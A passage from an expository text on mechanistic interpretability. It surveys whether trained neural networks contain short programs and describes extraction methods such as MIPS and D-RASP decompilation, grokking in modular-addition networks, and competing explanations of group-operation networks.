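The trained systems worked, but Wolfram could see no recognisable plan in them. He explains this with computational irreducibility, his term for processes whose outcome you can learn only by running them step by step. He thinks training collects lumps of irreducible computation that happen to fit together, much as someone might build a wall from stones found lying around instead of regular bricks, with no blueprint to explain the position of each stone. He expects the same to be broadly true of neural networks, with only occasional pockets that people can understand.

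Irreducibility alone does not rule out a short program. One of Wolfram's best-known examples, called Rule 30, fits on one line:

```
new = left ^ (centre | right)
```

The symbol `^` means "exclusive or" and `|` means "or". Anyone can read this rule and check that a computer follows it, but nobody knows a shortcut for predicting its pattern a million steps ahead. A program can therefore be short and readable even when its behaviour is unpredictable. Wolfram's claim about the stones is the part of his argument that counts against decomposition. If a network consists of a huge number of irregular pieces, each there only because it happened to help, a faithful program has to list them all.

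Wolfram's evidence for this comes from very small systems that learned by random mutation. Gradient descent on a large dataset might behave differently, and Mingard and colleagues' results suggest that networks are strongly biased toward simple functions, a bias Wolfram's grids may not share. The modular-addition network is a clear exception to his view, since people found a method in it. Wolfram and Furman disagree about how typical such exceptions are.

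### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety and is unrelated to the ARC puzzles, has proposed a conjecture relevant to the same disagreement. It was inspired by the mathematician Timothy Gowers's suggestion that when an outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. Eric Neyman set out a precise version for computation in *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025).

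The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which turn 3*n* bits into 3*n* bits and never give two inputs the same output. A circuit has property P if no input ending in *n* zeros produces an output that also ends in *n* zeros. If the circuit scrambled its inputs at random, each of the 2<sup>2*n*</sup> inputs ending in *n* zeros would have a 2<sup>−*n*</sup> chance of producing such an output, so you would expect about 2<sup>*n*</sup> of them to do so. For *n* = 10, that is about 1,024 inputs, and the chance of the circuit having property P is roughly 10<sup>−445</sup>.

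Some circuits have property P for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that only flips the last bit has it, because an input that ends in 0 always gives an output that ends in 1. The conjecture is that every circuit with property P has some reason of this sort, even if it is much less obvious. More exactly, there is a single efficient checking procedure that takes a circuit and a piece of advice, and it satisfies two conditions:

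1. For every circuit with property P, some advice of reasonable length makes the procedure accept. "Reasonable" means polynomial in the size of the circuit.
2. For 99% of random circuits, no advice makes it accept.

The advice acts as the explanation. It does not have to be a proof, since the procedure may wrongly accept up to 1% of random circuits. Without this leeway, every circuit with property P would have a short proof that it has P, which would contradict what most computer scientists believe about the limits of short proofs.

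The Alignment Research Center cares about the conjecture because a trained network has properties that would be extremely unlikely in a random one. For example, it predicts text well, and researchers would like to know that it never behaves disastrously on any input. If the conjecture is true and something similar holds for neural networks, such properties have explanations that a computer could check. That would count against the most pessimistic reading of Wolfram, on which a network works only because its pieces happen to fit.

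Even if Neyman's conjecture is true, it would provide much less than a readable program. Advice of polynomial length can be longer than the circuit itself, so the conjecture does not imply compression. Each piece of advice explains only one property, and it has to be usable by a computer, not necessarily understandable to a person. The conjecture also does not provide a way to find the advice, and it is about reversible circuits, so it applies to neural networks only by analogy. If the conjecture is false, some circuits have astonishing properties with no checkable explanation, and trained networks might be like them.

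### Existence and finding

Furman's hypothesis, the evidence for a simplicity bias, the bits-per-parameter estimate, Wolfram's argument and the no-coincidence conjecture all concern whether trained networks contain short programs. Uncomputability and the hardness of circuit discovery concern whether people or machines can find such programs, and these worst-case limits would apply even if every trained network contained one. The microprocessor analogy connects the two questions, because it gives a reason not to treat a failure to find a program as proof that none exists.

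Most of these arguments could be right at once. A large language model might contain a modest amount of orderly procedure, hundreds of gigabytes of facts and associations, and some irregular pieces that can't be summarized, and the orderly part might still be hard to find. The mathematics doesn't determine the proportions, which researchers can learn only by studying the insides of trained networks.

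## Programs extracted from small trained networks

The most direct test of whether a trained network contains a short program is to try to extract one. Researchers have mostly tried this on small networks that learned a single task with a known solution, because they can then recognise a correct program. Early methods mainly described a network's behaviour, while the latest ones rewrite its weights as code.

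### Automata from recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time, and its only memory of earlier items is a list of numbers called the hidden state. A finite automaton works similarly, but it has a fixed number of separate states and a table that gives the next state for each combination of current state and input symbol. If a network's hidden states fall into a few groups, and the states within each group behave alike, an automaton can do the same job.

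Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav used this similarity in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017). Their method builds on L\*, a 1987 algorithm that learns an automaton through two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether a string fits the rule, which here means whether the network accepts it. An equivalence query checks whether the whole automaton is right and, if not, returns a string the automaton gets wrong.

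Suppose a network accepts exactly the strings that contain an even number of 1s. It accepts the empty string and rejects "1", so the automaton needs at least two states. The network also accepts "0" and "11", like the empty string, and rejects "10", like "1". Two states are enough for these five strings if reading a 1 switches between the states and reading a 0 changes nothing.

The method can't answer an equivalence query by trying every string, since there are infinitely many. Instead, as *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains, it compares the learned automaton with a rougher one made by grouping the network's hidden states. If the two disagree about a string, the network's answer shows which is wrong, and the method corrects that one. It stops when the two agree or when it reaches a set limit.

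An automaton is precise, but it can need a great many states if the task requires much memory. For example, an automaton that outputs the bit it read ten steps earlier needs 1,024 (2<sup>10</sup>) states, one for each possible sequence of ten bits. A Python program can do the same job with only a short list and a loop.

### From hidden states to Python

In *Opening the AI black box* (2024), Michaud, Liao and colleagues replaced such tables with formulas and printed the result as Python. They called their method MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis). For each task, they first searched for the smallest recurrent network that solved it perfectly.

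MIPS then simplifies the network's weights without changing its behaviour, which is possible because you can rotate or stretch the hidden state and adjust the surrounding weights to compensate. It also rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.

This simplification can determine whether anyone can read the extracted program. For a network that learned to add up the last five numbers in a list, the unsimplified program contained lines such as `next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480`, while the simplified one stored the last five numbers in five variables and output `a+b+c+d+e`. Both programs describe the same network, which illustrates Olah's point that the hard part of reverse engineering is dividing memory into meaningful variables.

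Next, MIPS converts the hidden states into whole numbers or bits. If a hidden state takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for example, the gaps between them are all multiples of 1.5. The values are 1.5*k* + 0.2 for *k* = 1, 2, 4 and 5, so a program can store *k* instead. To find bits, MIPS looks for clusters. In a network that adds two binary numbers, 10,000 hidden states formed four tight clusters, one for each combination of two bits (the digit to write down and the carry). MIPS tries every way of matching clusters to bit patterns and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. There are 24 ways for two bits but about 20 trillion for four, so this step is practical only for very small memories.

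Finally, MIPS looks for short formulas that reproduce the tables. Its program for binary addition, slightly tidied, is:

```
b = 0
for c, d in zip(s, t):
    a = b ^ c ^ d
    b = b + c + d > 1
    ys.append(a)
```

Here `b` is the carry, `^` means "exclusive or", and `c` and `d` are the next digits of the two numbers, starting from the right. To add 3 and 1, which are 011 and 001 in binary, the program starts with 1 and 1, so it writes 0 and carries 1. The next digits are 1 and 0, which together with the carry again give 0 and a carry of 1. The last digits are both 0, so it writes the carried 1, giving 100, which is 4.

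This is the school method of addition in binary, and the network learned it from examples alone. Chollet had accepted that a network could represent such a procedure but doubted that training would usually find one. Michaud and colleagues also used a verification tool to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly. The proof doesn't cover the network itself, which works with inexact numbers, so small errors might build up on very long inputs.

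MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues had excluded every task that their networks could not learn perfectly, so the 30 failures occurred during extraction. For example, MIPS did not solve addition in any base from 3 to 7, although carrying works the same way as in binary.

MIPS failed on some tasks for two main reasons. Sometimes the hidden states lay only roughly on a grid, so the table had a few wrong entries and no short formula fitted it. Other networks, such as the one trained to find the most common number in a list, stored information in continuous quantities, which MIPS could not handle.

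The paper compares MIPS with GPT-4 Turbo, the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI offered in January 2024. The researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo two lists of ten numbers and three attempts per task. It solved 30 tasks, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The comparison is now dated, since the ARC-AGI-2 results suggest that current models would solve many more tasks. Michaud and colleagues wrote that their benchmark could not show MIPS to be better than any language model.

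The 32 extractions do not depend on the comparison with GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote new programs, whereas MIPS built its programs from a network's hidden states. But Michaud and colleagues counted a task as solved if the program got every answer right, and did not also intervene on the network to check that it and the program respond the same way.

### A programming language for transformers

A transformer processes all the positions in a text in parallel, so an automaton that reads one symbol at a time is an awkward description of it. In 2021, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav proposed RASP, a small programming language whose operations match what a transformer can compute.

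Bau Lab's *RASP* explains the main operations. `select` compares pairs of positions and marks those that meet a condition, such as "the position just before this one", which corresponds to an attention pattern. `aggregate` averages the values at the marked positions, as an attention head does. Element-wise operations change the value at each position separately, as the transformer's ordinary neurons do. Given the sequence 5, 8, 2, a `select` and an `aggregate` can copy the 5 to the 8's position and the 8 to the 2's position. An element-wise operation can then subtract the copied number from the original at each of those positions, giving 3 and −6.

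Tracr compiles RASP programs into transformer weights, giving researchers networks whose programs they already know. *Decompiling Tracr Transformers* describes an attempt to train another model to recover programs from weights, using pairs of programs and their compiled weights as training data. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), one public collection contains 121 RASP programs written by GPT-4, and another contains 86 programs with their compiled transformers.

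Compiled transformers let researchers test extraction tools on programs they planted themselves. But the attention in these transformers is "hard", meaning that each head attends only to certain positions, while heads in trained networks often spread their attention more widely. A tool that works on compiled transformers may therefore fail on trained networks, so some researchers have converted compiled transformers into versions with more realistic weights.

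In 2024, Zhou and colleagues proposed the RASP length-generalisation conjecture, which is that if a short RASP program solves a task, a transformer trained on short inputs will also succeed on longer ones. This is plausible because a program such as "copy the previous token" works the same way at any length. If the conjecture is right because the networks learn such programs, researchers should be able to extract them from the networks that generalise.

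### Translating a transformer exactly

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, tested this on transformers they had trained in the ordinary way. They translated each into a new RASP dialect, D-RASP, and then simplified the result. Earlier dialects often leave out details of real attention. C-RASP, for example, produces only counts and true-or-false values. D-RASP keeps the transformer's own attention formula, so it can represent attention spread over many positions.

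A D-RASP program starts with two variables. `token` records which token is at each position, and `pos` records the position's number. The `select` operation compares a variable *q* at position *i* with a variable *k* at position *s* and gives the pair a score,

*α*(*i*, *s*) = *q*(*i*)<sup>T</sup> *A* *k*(*s*),

where *A* is a table of numbers. If both variables are `token`, the table has one entry for every pair of tokens. The `aggregate` operation then turns the scores into weights and averages a variable *w* over all positions up to *i*:

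*v*(*i*) = Σ<sub>*s*</sub> *a*(*i*, *s*) *w*(*s*), with *a*(*i*, *s*) = exp *α*(*i*, *s*) / Σ<sub>*s′*</sub> exp *α*(*i*, *s′*).

At the end, an operation called `project` converts variables into scores for each possible next token.

The translation works because the residual stream is a sum. Information about a token can reach a layer directly or through one or more attention heads, and each route adds its own term. Huang and colleagues give each route a separate variable and calculate the tables by multiplying the network's weight matrices. They proved that the program gives the same output as the transformer, provided one component behaves simply.

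That component is layer normalisation, which divides the stream by its standard deviation at each layer. The divisor depends on all the terms, so they can no longer be treated separately. Huang and colleagues replace the divisor with a constant, and the translation is exact only if this replacement makes no difference. They cite earlier work in which language models adapted to a similar change with little loss of performance after some further training.

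The exact translation of even a small network can run to millions of lines. In a transformer with four layers and four heads per layer, each head adds its own version of every existing variable, so there are five times as many after the heads have run. The ordinary neurons in the layer then double this number, because Huang and colleagues split them into pieces that each take a single input. The number of variables therefore grows tenfold with each layer, from 2 to 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000. In the last layer, each of the four heads compares every one of 2,000 variables with every other, which takes about 16 million of the program's 16,201,616 lines.

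By the same count, a program for the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, would need about 6 × 10<sup>32</sup> lines. An exact program exists, as with the decision trees for ReLU networks, but it is too long for anyone to read.

### Cutting the program down

To shorten the program, Huang and colleagues look for connections the network can do without. They attach an adjustable gate to each connection and train the gates to keep the predictions close to the original network's while closing as many gates as possible. When a gate closes, a constant replaces the information that flowed through it. This is a form of ablation in which the constants are trained to do as little damage as possible.

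The pruning happens in stages, so the computer never has to write out all 16 million lines. It first removes connections between whole heads and layers, then splits only the surviving connections into individual variables, and finally removes unneeded comparisons between those variables.

The researchers then try to replace the remaining tables and functions with simple ones from a library. A table might become "the two tokens are equal" or "one position earlier", and a function might become "keep only the largest entry". If nothing in the library fits a table, they try to make most of its entries zero and the rest whole numbers. If nothing fits a function, they run it on examples and look at the outputs.

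They count a decompilation as successful if the program matches the network on at least 90% of inputs, a threshold they say they chose by common sense. They vary the pressure to close gates and keep the shortest program that passes. An input counts as a match only if the program and the network give the same answer, token for token, so the test is fairly strict for long answers. Still, a program can pass while differing from the network on one input in ten, and those differences belong to the remainder.

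### Two extracted programs

One task was to find the most frequent character in a string. The extracted program has three lines:

```
1. a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
2. logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
3. prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

Suppose the string is "abac". The network also receives a start marker and a separator at the end, so there are six positions. The empty brackets in line 1 mean that every position gets equal weight, so `a1` holds each token's share of the input, which is 2/6 for "a" and 1/6 for every other token. Line 2 uses each letter's share as its score and ignores the start marker and separator. Line 3 turns the scores into probabilities, and "a" gets the highest.

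The program works the same way on longer strings. In a string of 150 letters, a one-letter lead is a difference in share of only 1/152, but the library's tables multiply the shares by 10,000, so even this lead gives a clear winner.

Huang and colleagues extracted equivalent three-line programs from two networks of different sizes. The exact translation of the smaller network, which had a single layer, was 56 lines long, while the larger network's was 16,201,616 lines long. MIPS had failed on a similar task because it needed whole numbers or bits, whereas D-RASP can use the shares directly. Goh had this numerical kind of code in mind when he defended reverse compilation.

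A second task was to copy a list in which every number is different. Leaving out some special handling of the markers, the program is:

```
1. s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k==q-1))
2. a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
3. s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k==q))
4. a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
5. logits1 = project(inp=a2, op=(inp==out))
6. logits2 = project(op=(out==end))
7. prediction = softmax(logits1 + logits2)
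```

Lines 1 and 2 store the previous token at each position. For the list 7, 2, 9, this gives:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `token` | start | 7 | 2 | 9 | separator |
| `a1` (previous token) | none | start | 7 | 2 | 9 |

Lines 3 and 4 look for a position whose previous token equals the current one, and retrieve the token there. After the separator, the special handling makes the program look for the token that followed the start marker, so it outputs 7. With 7 as the current token, the program finds position 3, which follows a 7 and holds a 2, so it outputs 2. In the same way, it outputs 9 after the 2. After the 9, it finds only the separator, which supports no number, so line 6 makes it output the end marker.

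This works only if the numbers are all different. If the list contained 7 twice, followed once by 2 and once by 5, line 4 would return an equal mixture of 2 and 5.

The program is also more general than the usual circuit because it covers every list with one comparison. A circuit diagram for one list would show connections between particular positions. Since the relevant number could be at any position, a diagram for all lists would need connections from every position.

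### Which networks could be decompiled

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They used 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, and 17 formal languages. A formal language is a set of strings that follow a rule, and the network had to predict which symbols could come next. For each task, the table includes the network that did best on long inputs.

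| | Generalised to longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalise | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

On these tasks, every network that the researchers could decompile had generalised. This supports the explanation behind the length-generalisation conjecture, which is that transformers succeed on longer inputs because they have learned a short program. It also supports the inference that a network probably contains a program if it gives exact answers far from its training data.

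A one-layer transformer that learned to sort lists of up to 50 numbers also correctly sorted every tested list of 101 to 150 numbers. This result bears on Chollet's claim that a network that learned to sort five numbers would have to be trained again to sort ten. The program extracted from the transformer repeatedly finds the smallest number that is larger than the current one.

However, there were only about 150 possible numbers and no list repeated a number, so the longest lists contained nearly all of them. Sorting those lists was almost the same as counting. The network also trained on up to about 1.9 million lists, so the result does not answer Chollet's complaint that networks need too much data.

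The three algorithmic tasks on which the transformers did not generalise were binary addition, copying lists with repeated symbols, and parity (whether a string contains an even number of 1s). The addition transformer got only half of its answers right, even at the lengths it had trained on. Yet MIPS extracted exact programs for binary addition and parity from recurrent networks. A recurrent network can pass a carry or a running parity from one step to the next, but a transformer with a few layers has no such loop. So whether a network contains a short program can depend on its architecture as well as the task.

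Decompilation failed on five formal languages even though the networks for all five generalised, with 100% accuracy even on the longest inputs. This is evidence against simply equating generalising with being decompilable. One of the five languages consists of balanced brackets nested at most 3 deep. The method worked for brackets nested up to 2, 4 and 12 deep, so the network for depth 3 probably also computes something simple that the method missed.

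The program for depth 4 shows what that might be. Like the program for the most frequent character, it first calculates each symbol's share of the input. The start marker occurs once, so its share is always that of a single symbol, whatever the string's length. The program allows an opening bracket if the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing brackets is less than four times the start marker's share. After "(()", for example, the shares are 2/4 for opening brackets, 1/4 for closing brackets and 1/4 for the start marker. The difference is 1/4, less than 4/4, so another bracket may open. A bracket may also close, because there are more opening than closing brackets, but the string may not end yet.

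### Does failure mean there is no program?

Huang and colleagues attribute their failures on networks that did not generalise to the networks themselves, which they think probably rely on heuristics that have no short program. If they are right, these heuristics would be close to the patchwork that Chollet describes.

The evidence for this is less direct than the table suggests. On the algorithmic tasks, every failure occurred at the first stage, when the researchers replaced the divisor in layer normalisation with a constant. The failures therefore show directly that these networks depend on layer normalisation. Such a network could still contain a short program that uses the divisor, which this method would not find.

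The researchers tested this possibility by pruning the failed networks while leaving normalisation intact. Most still needed a large share of their connections to match their original behaviour, which makes a short program less likely. But so did the five formal-language networks that generalised but could not be decompiled, so a network that needs many of its connections does not always generalise poorly.

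Some networks may also fail decompilation because they behave erratically on long inputs, making mistakes that no short program would reproduce. To test this in a second experiment, the researchers took six networks that were nearly perfect at the training lengths but poor at the longest, and tried to match them only on inputs of up to 50 tokens. Three now passed the first stage of decompilation. The other three still failed almost completely, although their answers at these lengths were almost always right. A network can thus perform well within the training range using a mechanism that nobody has managed to simplify.

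Generalisation and decompilation were also slightly less closely linked when Huang and colleagues trained ten networks per task from different random starting weights. On a task of copying strings in which no pair of neighbouring symbols occurs twice, all ten networks generalised, but the researchers could decompile only seven. On a task that interleaved three majority votes, they decompiled two networks although none of the ten generalised. Networks trained on the same task sometimes yielded different programs, so an extracted program describes a particular network.

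Training does not always move towards the simplest mechanism either. Early in training, one of the copying networks had a program that used only `select` and `aggregate`, and the network was already over 99% accurate on long strings. After further training, its accuracy had hardly changed, but its program was more complicated, with an element-wise operation that combined three tokens at once.

### How readable the programs are

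A program can be longer than its line count suggests. The sorting program has five lines, but one uses a table with more than 20,000 entries, and another uses a learned function that the researchers explain only with example inputs and outputs. Both count toward the program's description length. Across all the printed programs, library entries replaced 34% of `select` operations, 30% of `project` operations and 19% of element-wise operations. Most operations therefore kept a learned table or function, although many of the tables have an obvious pattern, such as a diagonal line.

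Making a program more readable can also make it less faithful to the network. On average, replacing operations with library entries left the match with the network unchanged at 95%. But it cut the match from 92% to 80% in one program for the interleaved votes, and from 94% to 86% in one for counting. The most readable versions of these two programs fall below the researchers' own threshold.

The library also reflects what people already expected to find. One of its functions works only on strings of 0s and 1s, comparing how many there are of each, and earlier researchers had proposed the copying method. If a network used an unfamiliar algorithm, the pipeline might still shorten its program, but people would have to work out what the remaining functions do.

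### From small networks to language models

The transformers in the study had one to four layers and at most roughly 3 million weights. All followed GPT-2's design, including its way of representing positions, which most newer language models have replaced. More importantly, each network learned a single task with a short solution. Some researchers make extraction easier still by training transformers under constraints that keep them easy to translate into code, but Huang and colleagues used ordinary training.

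They doubt that a whole language model could be written as a simple RASP program, because its training data are so varied, including grammar and knowledge of the world. Estimates of how many facts a model can store also support this doubt.

Huang and colleagues think it is more plausible that a language model contains small programs for particular tasks. Their best evidence is that other researchers have found attention heads in real language models that work like the copying program above. No one has yet applied the decompilation method to such a model, where a copying program would share its heads and neurons with everything else the model does.

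## Modular addition and whether the extracted program is unique

Huang and colleagues sometimes extracted different programs from networks trained on the same task. The networks may have learned different programs, or several programs may describe a single network equally well, in which case the result depends partly on what the researcher was looking for. Modular addition is a good task for distinguishing these explanations because several teams have analyzed small networks that learned it and disagreed about what they found.

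### Adding on circles

To add two numbers modulo 113, you add them normally and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more. For example, 50 + 80 is 130, which becomes 17. Clocks work the same way with 12, since three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The model soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

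The trained network arranges the numbers 0 to 112 around several circles. On circle *k*, each number lies *k*/113 of a turn beyond the one before. On circle 14, 50 is at 22/113 of a turn, because 14 × 50 is 700, which leaves a remainder of 22 when divided by 113. Likewise, 80 is at 103/113. Adding the two angles gives 125/113 of a turn, which is the same position as 12/113, where 17 lies.

The network stores each position as a cosine and a sine. With *w* = 2π*k*/113, it combines them using the school identities

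cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*,
sin *w*(*a* + *b*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*,

and gives each possible answer *c* the score

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113).

The score is 1 when *c* is the right answer and lower otherwise. The network adds up the scores from five circles. For *a* = 50 and *b* = 80, with equal weight on each circle (the real weights differ somewhat), three of the 113 possible answers score as follows:

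| Circle *k* | *c* = 17 | *c* = 18 | *c* = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5.00 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

Circle 14 can hardly distinguish 25 from 17, because eight steps on it make 112/113 of a turn. The other circles settle the matter.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account against the network's weights and activations. The matrix that turns neuron activations into scores consists almost entirely of the ten predicted waves, a cosine and a sine for each circle. Of the 512 neurons, 433 mostly follow a single circle's frequency. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the predictions much worse, while removing everything else improved them.

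A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When the researchers replaced the scores with this sum, the loss fell to about a fifth of its previous value, so the other 5% does not help the network add. The extracted program leaves out that 5%, which makes it slightly better at the task than the network but an incomplete description of what the network computes.

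The researchers then used the program to analyse the network's training. At each stage, they measured how well the network did with only the five key frequencies, and how well it did on the training pairs without them. During the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs. Over the next 8,000, it gradually developed the circular method, although its accuracy on unseen pairs barely changed. Accuracy on those pairs jumped only afterwards, as the network lost the memorised answers.

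Weight decay, which constantly pulls the weights towards zero, seems to drive the change, because the circular method needs smaller weights than memorising. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the networks never generalised. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes grokking as a competition between memorising and generalising circuits. It credits this account, from Varma and colleagues (2023), with predicting "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when it is trained further on much less data. Halfway through training, the network contains both a memorised table and a program, so a description that includes only one of them is wrong.

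### The Clock and the Pizza

A few months later, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that similar networks can add in another way. They trained transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and others with fixed attention that gave every token the same weight. The networks with ordinary attention mostly used the method above, which the researchers call the Clock. The Clock has to multiply values that depend on *a* by values that depend on *b*, and ordinary attention makes this possible. The networks with fixed attention mostly used the other method, called the Pizza.

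The Pizza also puts the numbers on a circle, but it averages the two positions. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (Kitouni, Nolte et al., 2024) describes this as cutting the circle into labelled slices, finding the midpoint between the two numbers and reading the label on its slice. On a clock face, 1 and 3 add up to 4 o'clock, as do 12 and 4, and both midpoints lie in the direction of 2 from the centre. The pair 7 and 9 also adds up to 4 o'clock, but its midpoint lies towards 8, directly opposite. All pairs with this total have their midpoint on the line through 2 and 8, so two opposite slices share the label 4.

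The method breaks down when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, but the totals are 8 and 10. The Pizza's score for an answer is therefore the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite sides:

|cos(π*k*(*a* − *b*)/59)| × cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/59).

This factor let Zhong and colleagues distinguish the two methods. In a network with fixed attention, the score of the correct answer depended strongly on *a* − *b*, as expected for the Pizza. That network's accuracy was 32.8% when they kept only one circle and 91.4% when they kept three. Numbers that are opposite each other on one circle are usually not opposite on another, so additional circles help with the pairs that one circle handles poorly. The network with ordinary attention needed only three circles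 to get every answer right.

The researchers also checked how much of the fixed-attention network's output each formula explained, one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation and the Clock formula about 75%. Someone who knew only the Clock might have thought it was a good but incomplete explanation, when it was the wrong program. Comparing answers would not have exposed the mistake, because both methods add correctly. Either program would have met a threshold like the 90% match that Huang and colleagues used for decompilation.

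When the researchers gradually increased the share of ordinary attention, the networks switched from the Pizza to the Clock at a fairly sharp point. Wider networks switched later, and some networks probably used the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. Many used neither, and the Clock, the best-known program in the field, described only a minority of the networks in this experiment. Only about 34% of the one-layer transformers met the researchers' strict test for having their numbers on circles, and only 6% to 12% of the deeper ones did. The rest arranged their numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left the methods these networks used for later work.

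### Two explanations of the same network

Modular addition is an example of a group operation. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members into a member of the set, and a way to undo each combination. The 120 ways to shuffle five cards also form a group. Doing two shuffles in a row has the same effect as a single shuffle, and the order of the two usually matters.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that networks use a single method for all such tasks. The network represents each element as a matrix, so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix for their combination. It then compares the product with the matrix for every possible answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, so this method reduces to the Clock.

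Chughtai and colleagues tested it on seven groups, using two architectures and four random starting points for each. In their main network for five-card shuffles, two kinds of matrix explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores. When they removed the main matrix product from the neurons, the network did worse than guessing. Different networks used different kinds of matrix, even with the same architecture and training data. They concluded that networks share a family of methods, but that nobody can infer the details of one network from another.

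In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the set-up with shuffles of five and six cards. They concluded that these networks use a different method, which sorts shuffles into groupings called cosets. One coset contains every shuffle that moves card 1 to position 5.

A neuron can check for this coset by adding two numbers. Suppose the first shuffle moves card 1 to position 2. The combined shuffle then moves card 1 to position 5 only if the second shuffle moves the card in position 2 to position 5. The first number depends on where the first shuffle sends card 1, and could be, for example, 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 for positions 1 to 5. The second number depends on which position the second shuffle fills position 5 from, and uses the same values with the signs reversed. If the two positions match, the numbers cancel. Here they are 2 and −2, so the total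 is 0. If the second shuffle filled position 5 from position 4, the second number would be 2 and the total 4. A ReLU neuron outputs 0 whether the total is negative or zero, so another neuron does the same sum with the signs reversed. With 25 such checks, one for each card and position, the network can identify the combined shuffle. The networks also used other kinds of cosets.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on five-card shuffles. In 126 of them, removing every neuron that did not fit the coset pattern left accuracy unchanged. They then tested specific predictions:

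| Change to the network | What the coset account predicts | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the signs for both shuffles | The numbers still cancel | 100% |
| Reverse the signs for one shuffle only | The numbers no longer cancel | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | Each neuron becomes a cleaner check | 100%, with lower loss |

The matrix account gives no reason to expect an improvement, so the last result counts against it. Stander and colleagues also found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices, except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number. They proved that counting shared cosets would produce the same correlations that Chughtai and colleagues had found in the scores. Both teams had full access to a tiny network, all its possible inputs and a complete mathematical theory of the task. They both supported their accounts with ablations but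 still disagreed about what the network computes.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both teams had missed. The network learns a small set of vectors, and the matrices that Chughtai and colleagues described rearrange these vectors. For five-card shuffles, the set can consist of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and each shuffle's matrix rearranges them just as the shuffle rearranges the cards. The neurons compare pairs of these vectors. On this account, both teams had described part of the same mechanism.

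### Scoring an explanation by its proof

A third explanation of the same network would not help much without a way to compare explanations. Wu and colleagues used compact proofs, a method that Gross and colleagues introduced in 2024 and tested on networks that pick the largest of four numbers. The method is based on the idea that someone who understands a network should be able to prove how accurate it is without trying every input.

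The researchers write a checking program that takes the network's weights and the proposed explanation and returns a percentage. The network's true accuracy must be at least that high, even if the explanation is false. The method measures both how fast the program runs and how close its percentage is to the true accuracy, because neither is enough alone. A program that always returns 0% is fast and never wrong, but useless. A program that runs the network on all 14,400 pairs of shuffles gives the exact accuracy, but it is slow and doesn't use the explanation. A good explanation should allow a program that is much faster than the exhaustive one and still returns a percentage close to the true accuracy.

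Wu and colleagues' checking program works roughly as follows:

1. It uses the explanation to build an idealised version of the network.
2. For each pair of inputs, it calculates a minimum lead for the right answer over every wrong one in the idealised network.
3. It calculates the most by which the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
4. If the lead is large enough to survive that difference, the real network must also give the right answer.

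For example, if the right answer leads by 10 points and no score can be off by more than 4, the lead is at least 2 points even if both errors reduce it. If scores could be off by 6, the proof would fail for that input, although the network might still be right.

For five-card shuffles, the proofs ran three times faster than checking every pair, and they guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the trained networks. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone, which is good evidence that their own explanation is more complete.

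But for the other 55% of networks, the guarantee was below 95%. Some of these networks may use a mechanism that the explanation omits. Others may follow the explanation with small irregularities, which the proof must assume all push towards the wrong answer. In either case, the unexplained part is too large to ignore. The threefold reduction in computation compared with checking every input is also modest, although checking every input is impossible for any network that reads ordinary text.

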